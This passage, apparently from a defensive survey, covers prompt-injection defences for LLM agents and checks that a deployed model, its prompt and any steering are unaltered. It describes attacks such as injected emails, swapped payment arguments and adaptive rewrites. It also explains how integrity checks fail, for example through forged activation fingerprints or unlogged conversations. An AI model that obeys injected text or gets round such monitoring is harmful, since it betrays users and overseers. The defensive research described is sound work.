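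1. Run the model on pairs of episodes that differ in one factor, such as how much authority the injected text claims or whether the user has told the agent to follow the document. Average the activations over the injected text, then subtract the average of similar episodes so that the topic of the text can't influence the result.
2. At each layer, build a contrastive vector that points from the injections the model resisted to those it followed.
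3. Rank the candidate directions. A good one comes out similar when computed from separate parts of the data, and it still separates followed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.
4. Test whether the direction controls behaviour. Subtracting it must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more.
5. Recompute the direction from the full set of examples, find a steering strength at which the model still does its work, and deploy it.

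The fourth step matters because a direction can predict behaviour without controlling it. One candidate separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. The direction Russinovich chose for Llama-3.1-8B passed, raising attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% when added. Random directions didn't raise attack success on any model tested. On four of the five models, steering along the chosen direction could both raise and lower the rate. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already followed every injection in this test, so adding the direction couldn't raise the rate.

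A separate check makes sure that the model still acts. A heavily steered model might stop calling tools altogether, which would bring attack success to zero and make the agent useless. Russinovich therefore compared how often the model took no action with and without the defence, and rejected settings that raised this rate. (Where the undefended rate was zero, the results were reported without a fixed limit.)

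The deployed edit changes each tool-result token's activation $h$ at a few layers, usually three:

$$h' = \|h\|\, \frac{h - \alpha s\, \hat{d}}{\|h - \alpha s\, \hat{d}\|}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $s$ is how much activations in the fitting data normally vary along $\hat{d}$. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one restores the activation's original length. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, $\hat{d} = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha s = 3$, subtraction gives $(0, 4)$ and rescaling gives $(0, 5)$.

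The edit applies to every tool-result token while the model reads its input, whether or not the text looks suspicious, so an attacker has no detector to fool. The serving software only needs the start and end of each tool result, which it already tracks. The edit doesn't apply to the user's message, the system prompt or the tokens the model writes, although the tokens it writes still draw on the edited activations through attention.

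Russinovich tested five open models on 180 attacked episodes from AgentDojo. Benign utility is given as a percentage of what the undefended model achieved.

| Model | Compromised without defence | Compromised with CounterSteer | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
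| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The Llama result is the least informative, because that model completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks even without a defence. The utility figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from scoring that does not penalise unusual spaces and dashes in the output. Without that correction, the figure is 85.2%.

Part of the performance loss appears only when the model has to reason about steered text. When exam questions were placed inside tool results, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy didn't change on school maths, but it fell by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following detailed instructions. Random steering vectors of the same size reduced benign utility at least as much as the vector used in the defence. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the vector's size, and a better direction wouldn't remove it.

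Other defences preserved more benign utility or blocked more attacks, but rarely did both. On gpt-oss-20b, the text filter PIGuard cut the compromise rate to 1.1% but kept only 58% of benign utility. PromptGuard-2, another filter, kept all benign utility but left 20.5% of episodes compromised. In a separate comparison, a version of SecAlign trained on the same model did about as well as CounterSteer, with 9 compromised episodes to CounterSteer's 12.

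### Attacks on CounterSteer, and the argument problem

An adaptive attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 67% of the time without a defence and 17.5% of the time with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73% and 18.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker succeeded too rarely without a defence for this test to show how much CounterSteer helped. Russinovich didn't run adaptive attacks on the Gemma or GLM models.

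A white-box attacker gained little from knowing the exact steering vector. Gradient-based attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes, which is compatible with a true success rate between 1% and 13%. Russinovich also replayed 2,052 episodes using attacks that people had written for an earlier competition, and none succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the total suggests, because only 128 of the episodes succeeded against the undefended model.

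The main weakness is in arguments, the details an agent fills in when it uses a tool. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill, text in a retrieved document may change the account number for that legitimate payment. Against gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer, a search over 24 wordings per case found a successful attack of this kind in 13 of 18 cases. When the attacker wanted the agent to use a different tool, the search succeeded in 3 of 18.

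CounterSteer reduced the success rate of individual attempts to change an argument from 71% to 30%. The trained SecAlign model failed in only 1 of the 18 cases, although its training had included similar wordings.

Probe results suggest why steering struggles here. Probes on the injected text predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's argument no better than chance (AUROC 0.53), while probes at the point where the model wrote the argument reached 0.82–0.90. Between those two points, the model had usually quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then accepted it. Editing the tool-result tokens happens too early to intervene in this process. Steering while the model wrote didn't help either, with 4 successful attacks in 65 cases compared with 5 without it.

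CounterSteer also isn't meant for tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. In the AgentDojo test, every remaining compromise on gpt-oss-20b came from such a task. Steering can't determine which of the document's instructions the user meant to authorise.

The defence does not depend on fixing role confusion in general. Steering along a direction for the user role changed attack success in gpt-oss-20b but had no effect in Qwen3-30B.

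### Steering against a malicious system prompt

CounterSteer assumes that the system prompt is trustworthy, but Grok's case showed that someone inside a company can change it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can counteract such a change.

In an honesty test, the system prompt gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The prompt also told the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The affected user then asked about the mistake. A second test used prompts that made the model dismissive towards people in distress.

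From 50 training scenarios for each test, the team fitted a classifier to separate the activations of good and bad replies. It gives a direction $\hat{v}$ of length one and a threshold $m$. An activation's reading is $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$, and a reading below $m$ counts as misaligned. The simplest of the three methods is ordinary steering, with the same vector added to every token. The other two leave a token alone unless $\rho < m$. One moves the reading to a fixed target $t$, much like the correction for picture borders, with the target chosen from the typical readings of good replies. The other reflects the reading across the threshold:

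$$h' = h + (t - \rho)\,\hat{v} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

Suppose the threshold is 2, the target is 5 and $\alpha = 1$. A token with a reading of 1 moves to 5 under the first formula and to 3 under the second. A token with a reading of −4 moves to 5 under the first and to 8 under the second. A token with a reading of 3 is above the threshold and doesn't move, so tokens that already look honest keep their original activations.

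On Llama-3.3-70B, all three methods recovered much of the lost honesty, scoring about 62–77 out of 100, and the replies stayed coherent. Adding the same vector everywhere damaged general abilities the most and made long conversations repetitive, while reflection damaged general abilities the least. The target method also hurt the Llama model when steering for honesty, because ordinary text often fell below the threshold and was steered unnecessarily. Herbster and colleagues repeated the work on Qwen3.6-27B, where the target method didn't have this problem.

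The honesty vector also reduced dishonesty that came from fine-tuning rather than a system prompt. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the Llama model scored 46.2% on a standard honesty benchmark. Steering with the vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with reflection.

This defence is useful against someone who can edit the prompt but not the serving software, since anyone who controls the software can remove the vector. It also covers only the traits the operator thought to measure. A prompt like Grok's, which made the model bring up a political topic in unrelated answers, might not register as dishonest, and the study didn't test such a prompt.

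### Separating the plan from the data

Training and steering try to make the model ignore bad instructions. A system-level defence assumes that the model will sometimes obey them and limits the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL (2025). As *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, a privileged model works only with trusted instructions, a quarantined model handles untrusted data, and a custom interpreter (the program that runs the plan) enforces the rules.

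Suppose a user writes, "Summarise Alice's latest email and send the summary to Bob." Alice's account has been hacked, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger.

The privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email from Alice, summarises it and sends the result to Bob. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it, here the user and Alice. The quarantined model then reads the email and returns a summary. It has no tools, so even if it follows the injected instruction, it can only return a bad summary. The email cannot add a step to the program or replace Bob with the stranger.

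The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. A simple pair of rules for a value $y$ computed from inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

$$\text{trust}(y) = \min_j\, \text{trust}(x_j), \qquad \text{readers}(y) = \bigcap_j\, \text{readers}(x_j)$$

Trusted inputs have the value 1 and untrusted inputs have 0, so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Only people allowed to read every input may read the result. In the example, Bob's address has trust 1 because it came from the user. The summary has trust 0, and Bob isn't among its readers. If the policy allows email only to people who may read the content, the interpreter stops and asks the user whether to send Bob a summary of Alice's email. The user approves it because that is what they intended.

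If the request had been to send the summary to "the address Alice gives in her email", the recipient would have trust 0. A policy that requires trusted recipients would stop the message and show the address to the user. This check covers the kind of attack that gets past CounterSteer most easily.

### What separation guarantees, and what it costs

The guarantee covers actions, and Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* that such rules do little against an attacker who only wants false information or a phishing link to appear in a summary. The user could still approve sending Bob a misleading message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that hostile data can do harm through a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

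Information can also leak through the steps a program takes. If a program messages Bob only when Alice's email mentions a merger, Bob learns something about the email just by receiving a message. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated such side channels against their own system.

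These systems depend on correct labels. They generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so text that a user pastes from a malicious page is trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, a related system, also trusts data that someone forgot to label. Someone must also write sensible policies, because a rule that lets the agent email anyone protects very little.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's utility vary widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite a published result for OpenAI's o3 model, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. No injections within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The defence used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. For GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists a published benign utility of 53.6% with CaMeL, compared with 83.0% for the paper's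 own undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on banking tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a newer system that always enforces its rules and completes about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with CaMeL's checks turned off. Its security properties have machine-checked proofs, but the agent still failed in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Proofs cover only the properties they state, so a benchmark may count other outcomes as attacks.

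### When the plan has to change

CaMeL fixes its plan before reading any outside data. That works for summarising one email, but a coding agent that meets an unexpected error must read the error message before deciding what to do. In their March 2026 position paper, Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents need to revise both their plans and their permissions as they work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a revision, so a defence with a fixed plan can look more practical on AgentDojo than it would in an office.

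When a plan can be revised, outside text can influence it. Xiang and colleagues propose a design in which one component drafts the plan and the policy, another approves them, a third chooses each action, and a fourth checks that action against the policy. A language model may have to judge whether a change is reasonable, but it should see only a short structured description of the change, never the raw web page or email.

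Progent, another system-level defence, is easier to add to an existing agent because it only checks tool calls against a list of permissions. For the email task, the list might allow reading messages from Alice and sending one message to Bob. Narisetty and colleagues quote a published result in which Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Xiang and colleagues object that Progent lets a language model update the permissions after reading unrestricted outside text, so an attacker could target that update step.

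Some decisions require the user's judgement. If someone asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, no rule can determine which ones they consider urgent. But if a system asks too often, people may stop reading the questions. Kang and colleagues' system, IntentGuard, has the model list the instructions it intends to follow, then searches the input for the source of each one. It alerts the user only when an intended instruction came from untrusted text, so an email containing homework instructions shouldn't trigger an alert if the model doesn't intend to follow them. In one test with Qwen3-32B browsing the web, IntentGuard cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5%. The defence depends on the model listing its intended instructions accurately, and RETA's failures show that a model's written reasoning can differ from what it does.

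### Why results on fixed attacks mislead

Most published defences initially show a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attack wordings. That rate is an average over the set, but a determined attacker needs only one wording that works. If a defence stops 99 of 100 wordings, the measured success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the remaining wording can use it every time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that only change the prompt, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

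Meta-SecAlign was among the 12, and Narisetty and colleagues give its adaptive rate as 96%. Another team, He and colleagues, measured 5% and 12.5% for the same defence. The two teams used different models, tasks and attack budgets, so an adaptive result also depends on the strength of the attacker. RETA, CoER and CounterSteer have all faced adaptive attacks, but only from the people who built them. An independent team with a larger budget might well find higher rates.

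Weak benchmarks can also make defences look more effective than they are. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a second model clean each tool result before the agent read it, and this simple step cut attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to 0% with GPT-4o. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too easy, and they found bugs and flawed scoring in several popular benchmarks. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a replication study's recommendation that researchers report whether the attacker's goal was possible. For example, an attack that tries to make an agent pay someone will always fail if the agent has no payment tool.

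System-level defences have had less adaptive testing than trained models and filters. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, with Qwen2.5-7B. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while an attack adapted by hand to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Because the adapted attack did worse than the standard ones, it was probably a poor attack, and the team calls the result one small data point. Still, there is good reason to expect fixed rules to hold up better than filters, because a rule that only allows messages to Bob still applies when a reworded email misleads the model.

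### Advice to people who build agents

Researchers at companies that build and run AI systems gave similar advice in 2026. Xiang and colleagues recommend starting with the system's structure and using trained models for narrow decisions inside it. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, describes CounterSteer as one component and recommends adding controls on where arguments come from whenever a wrong argument would cause serious harm.

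Security practitioners had reached much the same view of filters. Narisetty and colleagues cite guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, that a model used to screen for injections is itself vulnerable to injection. They compare the problem to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers solved that problem by setting the structure of the command before adding the user's text, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. Ordinary language has no structure that can be set in this way, so these defences restrict the agent's actions instead.

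For the email assistant, I'd begin with permissions, because they take little effort to set up and don't depend on recognising an attack. An assistant that only summarises messages doesn't need a tool that sends them. If it has to send messages, the user should supply or approve the recipients. Training or steering the model to resist injected instructions reduces how often those checks have to block an action, and it is the only one of these defences that helps when the attacker wants a misleading summary.

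## Checking that the deployed model and its instructions are unaltered

Defences against prompt injection don't stop someone who controls the server, because that person can switch them off. Catching an insider or intruder requires comparing the running system with the one the provider declared, using evidence that the manipulator can't forge. The evidence can come from the files before they load, the software while it runs, or the model's replies.

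### Signed weights and steering files

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since someone signed it. The signer computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a different hash, so the check fails.

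The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working with any file format and models of any size. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person checking a model also states whose signature they expect. Otherwise, an attacker could sign an altered model with their own key and it would pass the check. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is already adopting it.

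Signatures could also protect steering files. *From Model to Trust* (2025), a SciPy conference talk, extends signing to datasets and other files that accompany a model. But none of the eight steering tools that Yan and colleagues audited checked signatures.

A signature covers a file only up to the moment the server loads it. An operator can add a steering vector afterwards without changing the signed weights. A server could refuse unsigned steering files, but whoever controls the server could remove that rule.

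### Attestation of the running software

Hardware attestation addresses this gap by having a chip report which software is running. As the machine starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software $s_t$ together with the result so far:

$$m_t = H(m_{t-1} \,\|\, s_t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one item follows the other. The final value depends on every piece of software and on the order in which it loaded. The chip signs this value, and a separate keyserver compares it with the value for approved software. The keyserver releases the key that decrypts the model's weights only if the two values match, so a modified serving program never gets a usable model.

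noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a consultancy's review, describes such a design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs, who called it an early sketch in June 2025. Google's Private AI Compute already validates machines in this way, but against Google's own internal reference values, so outsiders still have to trust Google. Anthropic acknowledges that the decision about which software to trust ultimately rests with the keyserver, and is exploring designs in which other organisations validate the code and run independent keyservers.

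Attestation detects only changes to what the chip measures. Suppose the approved software can load a steering vector from a settings file, as llama.cpp can. If the chip measures the program but not the settings, the attestation report is the same with and without the vector. A change to the system prompt also goes undetected if the prompt isn't measured. An operator can include the settings and the system prompt in the measurement. For steering vectors, the alternative is to leave the steering code out of the approved software.

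*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists further limits. Users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited, and current systems generally aren't practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Why honest machines give different answers

An auditor can avoid relying on the server's hardware by running the same input through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the replies. But two machines can give different replies even when neither has been tampered with.

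Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then computed from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different replies.

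This variation is mostly predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-identical results by fixing the type of GPU, the software versions, the weights, the way the model was split between GPUs and the number of requests processed together. The exceptions were a few models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of these conditions, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so a provider would need to log one extra whole number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers.

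Another option, used in *EigenAI* (2026), is to serve the model with software that always adds numbers in the same order, so that independent reruns match exactly. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one early version of this approach and minimal overhead for a newer one from DeepSeek.

### Recomputing a sample of replies

When exact agreement isn't possible, an auditor can allow for normal variation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's last-layer activations every 32 tokens. Each fingerprint contains the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and takes up 258 bytes, so a 2,000-token reply needs about 16 kilobytes. The auditor runs the declared model on the declared prompt and the reply, then compares the resulting activations with the fingerprints. This is faster than generating the reply because the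 model can process all its tokens at once.

The main measure counts how many of the 128 stored values differ in their exponent, which sets a number's scale. Honest reruns on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches, and the auditor rejects anything above 38. When the provider secretly added a system prompt telling the model to praise tacos, there were at least 67 mismatches. Prompts telling it to promote a vitamin supplement or to avoid the subject of poverty produced at least 95 and 74, respectively. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. The team chose the thresholds after seeing the error statistics, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. Small prompt changes and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect.

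TOPLOC has a more serious weakness against deliberate manipulation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, run the correct model over it and submit the resulting fingerprint. This doesn't help a provider trying to save money, because it still has to run the expensive model, but the extra run would hardly deter an insider who wants to slant a reply. Fingerprints are therefore better at detecting cheaper substitute models than at detecting covert steering.

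Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, closes this loophole by checking how the provider chose each token. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to each logit $\ell_i$ and taking the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed that generated the noise, they can repeat the choice. They then measure how far the provider's token $t$ fell short of the winner:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

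Here $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. In the Dallas example, "Austin" had a logit of 5 and "Houston" had 3. With $T = 1$ and noise of −0.3 and 1.2, the totals are 4.7 and 4.2, so an honest server picks "Austin". If the reply contains "Houston" instead, the chosen token's total is 0.5 below the highest, far more than rounding would normally explain.

Honest servers matched the auditor's token more than 98% of the time. Token-DiFR needed no more than 300 tokens to detect weights secretly compressed to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting subtler compression took about 1,000–5,000 tokens. On one model served on several types of GPU, the simplest version of the score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

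The customer or a third party has to supply the seed, because a dishonest provider could search for one that produces the output it wants. For "Houston", which has a probability of about 12%, the search would take about eight tries on average. Auditors can avoid seeds by requesting replies at temperature zero, but a provider could then behave honestly on those requests and not on others.

Both methods need the model's weights, so outsiders can check open models, but the provider of a closed model would have to check its own traffic, ideally through staff who have no control over the servers. Such checks would also help catch bugs. Karvonen and colleagues note that a bug in Anthropic's service degraded replies for weeks before anyone detected it.

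Auditors can recompute a random sample of records instead of all of them, and their chance of finding a false record grows with the number they check. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies one record in 1,000. Cankaya's figures suggest that about 30 server processors could do this many checks a day on a large model, including the extra work of imitating GPU rounding. But if an insider steers one conversation in a million, the same 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of including a steered one.

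### Proving each reply

Cryptographic proofs can let a customer check every reply without needing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and lists tampering with the token stream among the threats it addresses.

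Proofs of inference still require a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs took roughly 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

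FlashProve also leaves gaps that a manipulator could use. Solberg (2026) notes that by default it checks only one token per proof and that it doesn't check random sampling. Solberg's system, Sable, covers every token of the reply, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. A proof takes 41–50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Sable suits only open models because its proofs could gradually reveal the weights.

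Both systems avoid rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Two Qwen3 models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and school maths. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for models served in the ordinary way, partly because customers can't check which hidden prompt a provider used. The proofs keep that prompt secret, so a customer still couldn't judge its instructions.

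### Comparing an API with a reference

Customers who have no proof, fingerprint or seed can still compare replies statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from an API, then tests whether both sets could come from the same model. One such test uses a measure of similarity $k$ between two replies, such as the share of positions where their characters match:

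$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

The bars indicate averages, $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the API. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each source and 0.5 between the two sources, the result is 0.2. If all three averages are equal, the result is zero.

Later tests are cheaper or need less access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request one token at a time and track the probabilities that the API returns. Their test detected a single step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier audits. It compares an API's current probabilities with its earlier ones, so it can't distinguish a malicious change from a routine update.

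*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the official one, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons, though so few comparisons are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. The method won't detect changes to the official service itself.

These tests are poorly suited to finding a changed system prompt. Honest providers often add undocumented prompts and settings (*API-TAIL*, 2026), so flagging every such difference would lead to many false accusations of cheating. *KBF* is designed to tolerate prompt changes. *API-TAIL* also considers a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which is harder to detect. Steering only the answers about one company would be even harder to detect, unless the auditor happened to ask about that company.

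### What each check would catch

The published tests of TOPLOC and Token-DiFR didn't include steering vectors, so the entries for steering follow from how each check works.

| Check | Altered weights | Added steering vector | Changed system prompt | Injected web text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | Yes, if altered after signing | Only if the server refuses unsigned steering files | Only if the prompt is also signed | No | In use for models, proposed for steering files |
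| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the measurement covers them | Yes, if it covers steering settings | Yes, if it covers the prompt | No | In use in some services |
| Activation fingerprints | Large changes, unless the provider runs the correct model afterwards | Same as for weights | Same as for weights | No | Public research code |
| Recomputation with a shared seed | Yes, with enough tokens | Probably, with enough tokens | Probably, with enough tokens | No | Public research code |
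| Cryptographic proofs | Yes, for the tokens covered | Yes, for the tokens covered | Yes, if the proof names the prompt | No | Prototypes |
| Comparison of outputs | Often | Only if it affects the test questions | Unreliably | No | Researchers have audited commercial APIs |
| Approval and change logs | Yes, if they cover weights | Yes, if they cover steering settings | Yes, unless someone bypasses them | No | Partly in use |

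None of these checks detects injected web text, because the text reaches an unaltered model as ordinary input. A trusted copy of the model, given the same web page, will produce the same hijacked reply. The log kept for recomputation can still help investigators, because it contains the page.

Recomputation can help expose an insider who changes the system prompt. If the altered prompt is in the log, a reviewer can find the change by comparing it with the approved prompt. If the insider logs the approved prompt instead, the recomputed tokens won't match the reply. The insider's best option is to keep the conversation out of the log, so someone else needs to control the log.

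### Controlling who can make changes

Technical checks need an approved version to compare with, and someone has to control what gets approved. People can bypass an ordinary review process, as someone did at xAI to make an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The company responded by promising stricter approval checks and a monitoring team. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI hadn't explained how an unauthorised person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

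A rule that two people must approve each change works only if the server enforces it. For example, the server could refuse to load a prompt unless both its author and a reviewer have signed it. Steering needs the same control, since someone who can start the server or attach a vector to one user's request can change the model's behaviour without touching the prompt.

Someone who makes an unauthorised change may also try to alter the change log. To guard against this, each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link, and a copy can be kept where server administrators can't edit it. Customers may also have to turn logging on themselves. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't record requests to its models by default.

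Publishing system prompts lets outsiders review the instructions. xAI invited the public to comment on every change, and techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* listed xAI and Anthropic among the few major companies it checked that had published theirs. Outsiders can read those prompts but must rely on xAI's own account of its approval checks and monitoring team. The published text may also differ from the live prompt, as Willison found with Grok. Attestation could reveal such a difference if the measurement included a hash of the prompt, because anyone could then hash the published text and compare the two.

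### Integrity and safety

All of these checks test integrity (whether the running system is the one its provider declared), not safety (whether the declared system is harmless). A supplier can validly sign a steering vector made from poisoned texts. A provider can publish a system prompt instructing the model to mislead people, then prove that it used exactly that prompt.

When Google (2023) proposed signing models with Sigstore, it similarly said that a signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. It also recommended recording how each model was built, which would help investigators trace a harmful model to its source.

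Integrity checks make safety tests more useful. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives the example of a user who wants to know whether the running model is the one outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Steering a model doesn't change the hash of its weights, so the evaluators have to record the system prompt and any steering vectors along with the weights for this comparison to rule out covert steering.
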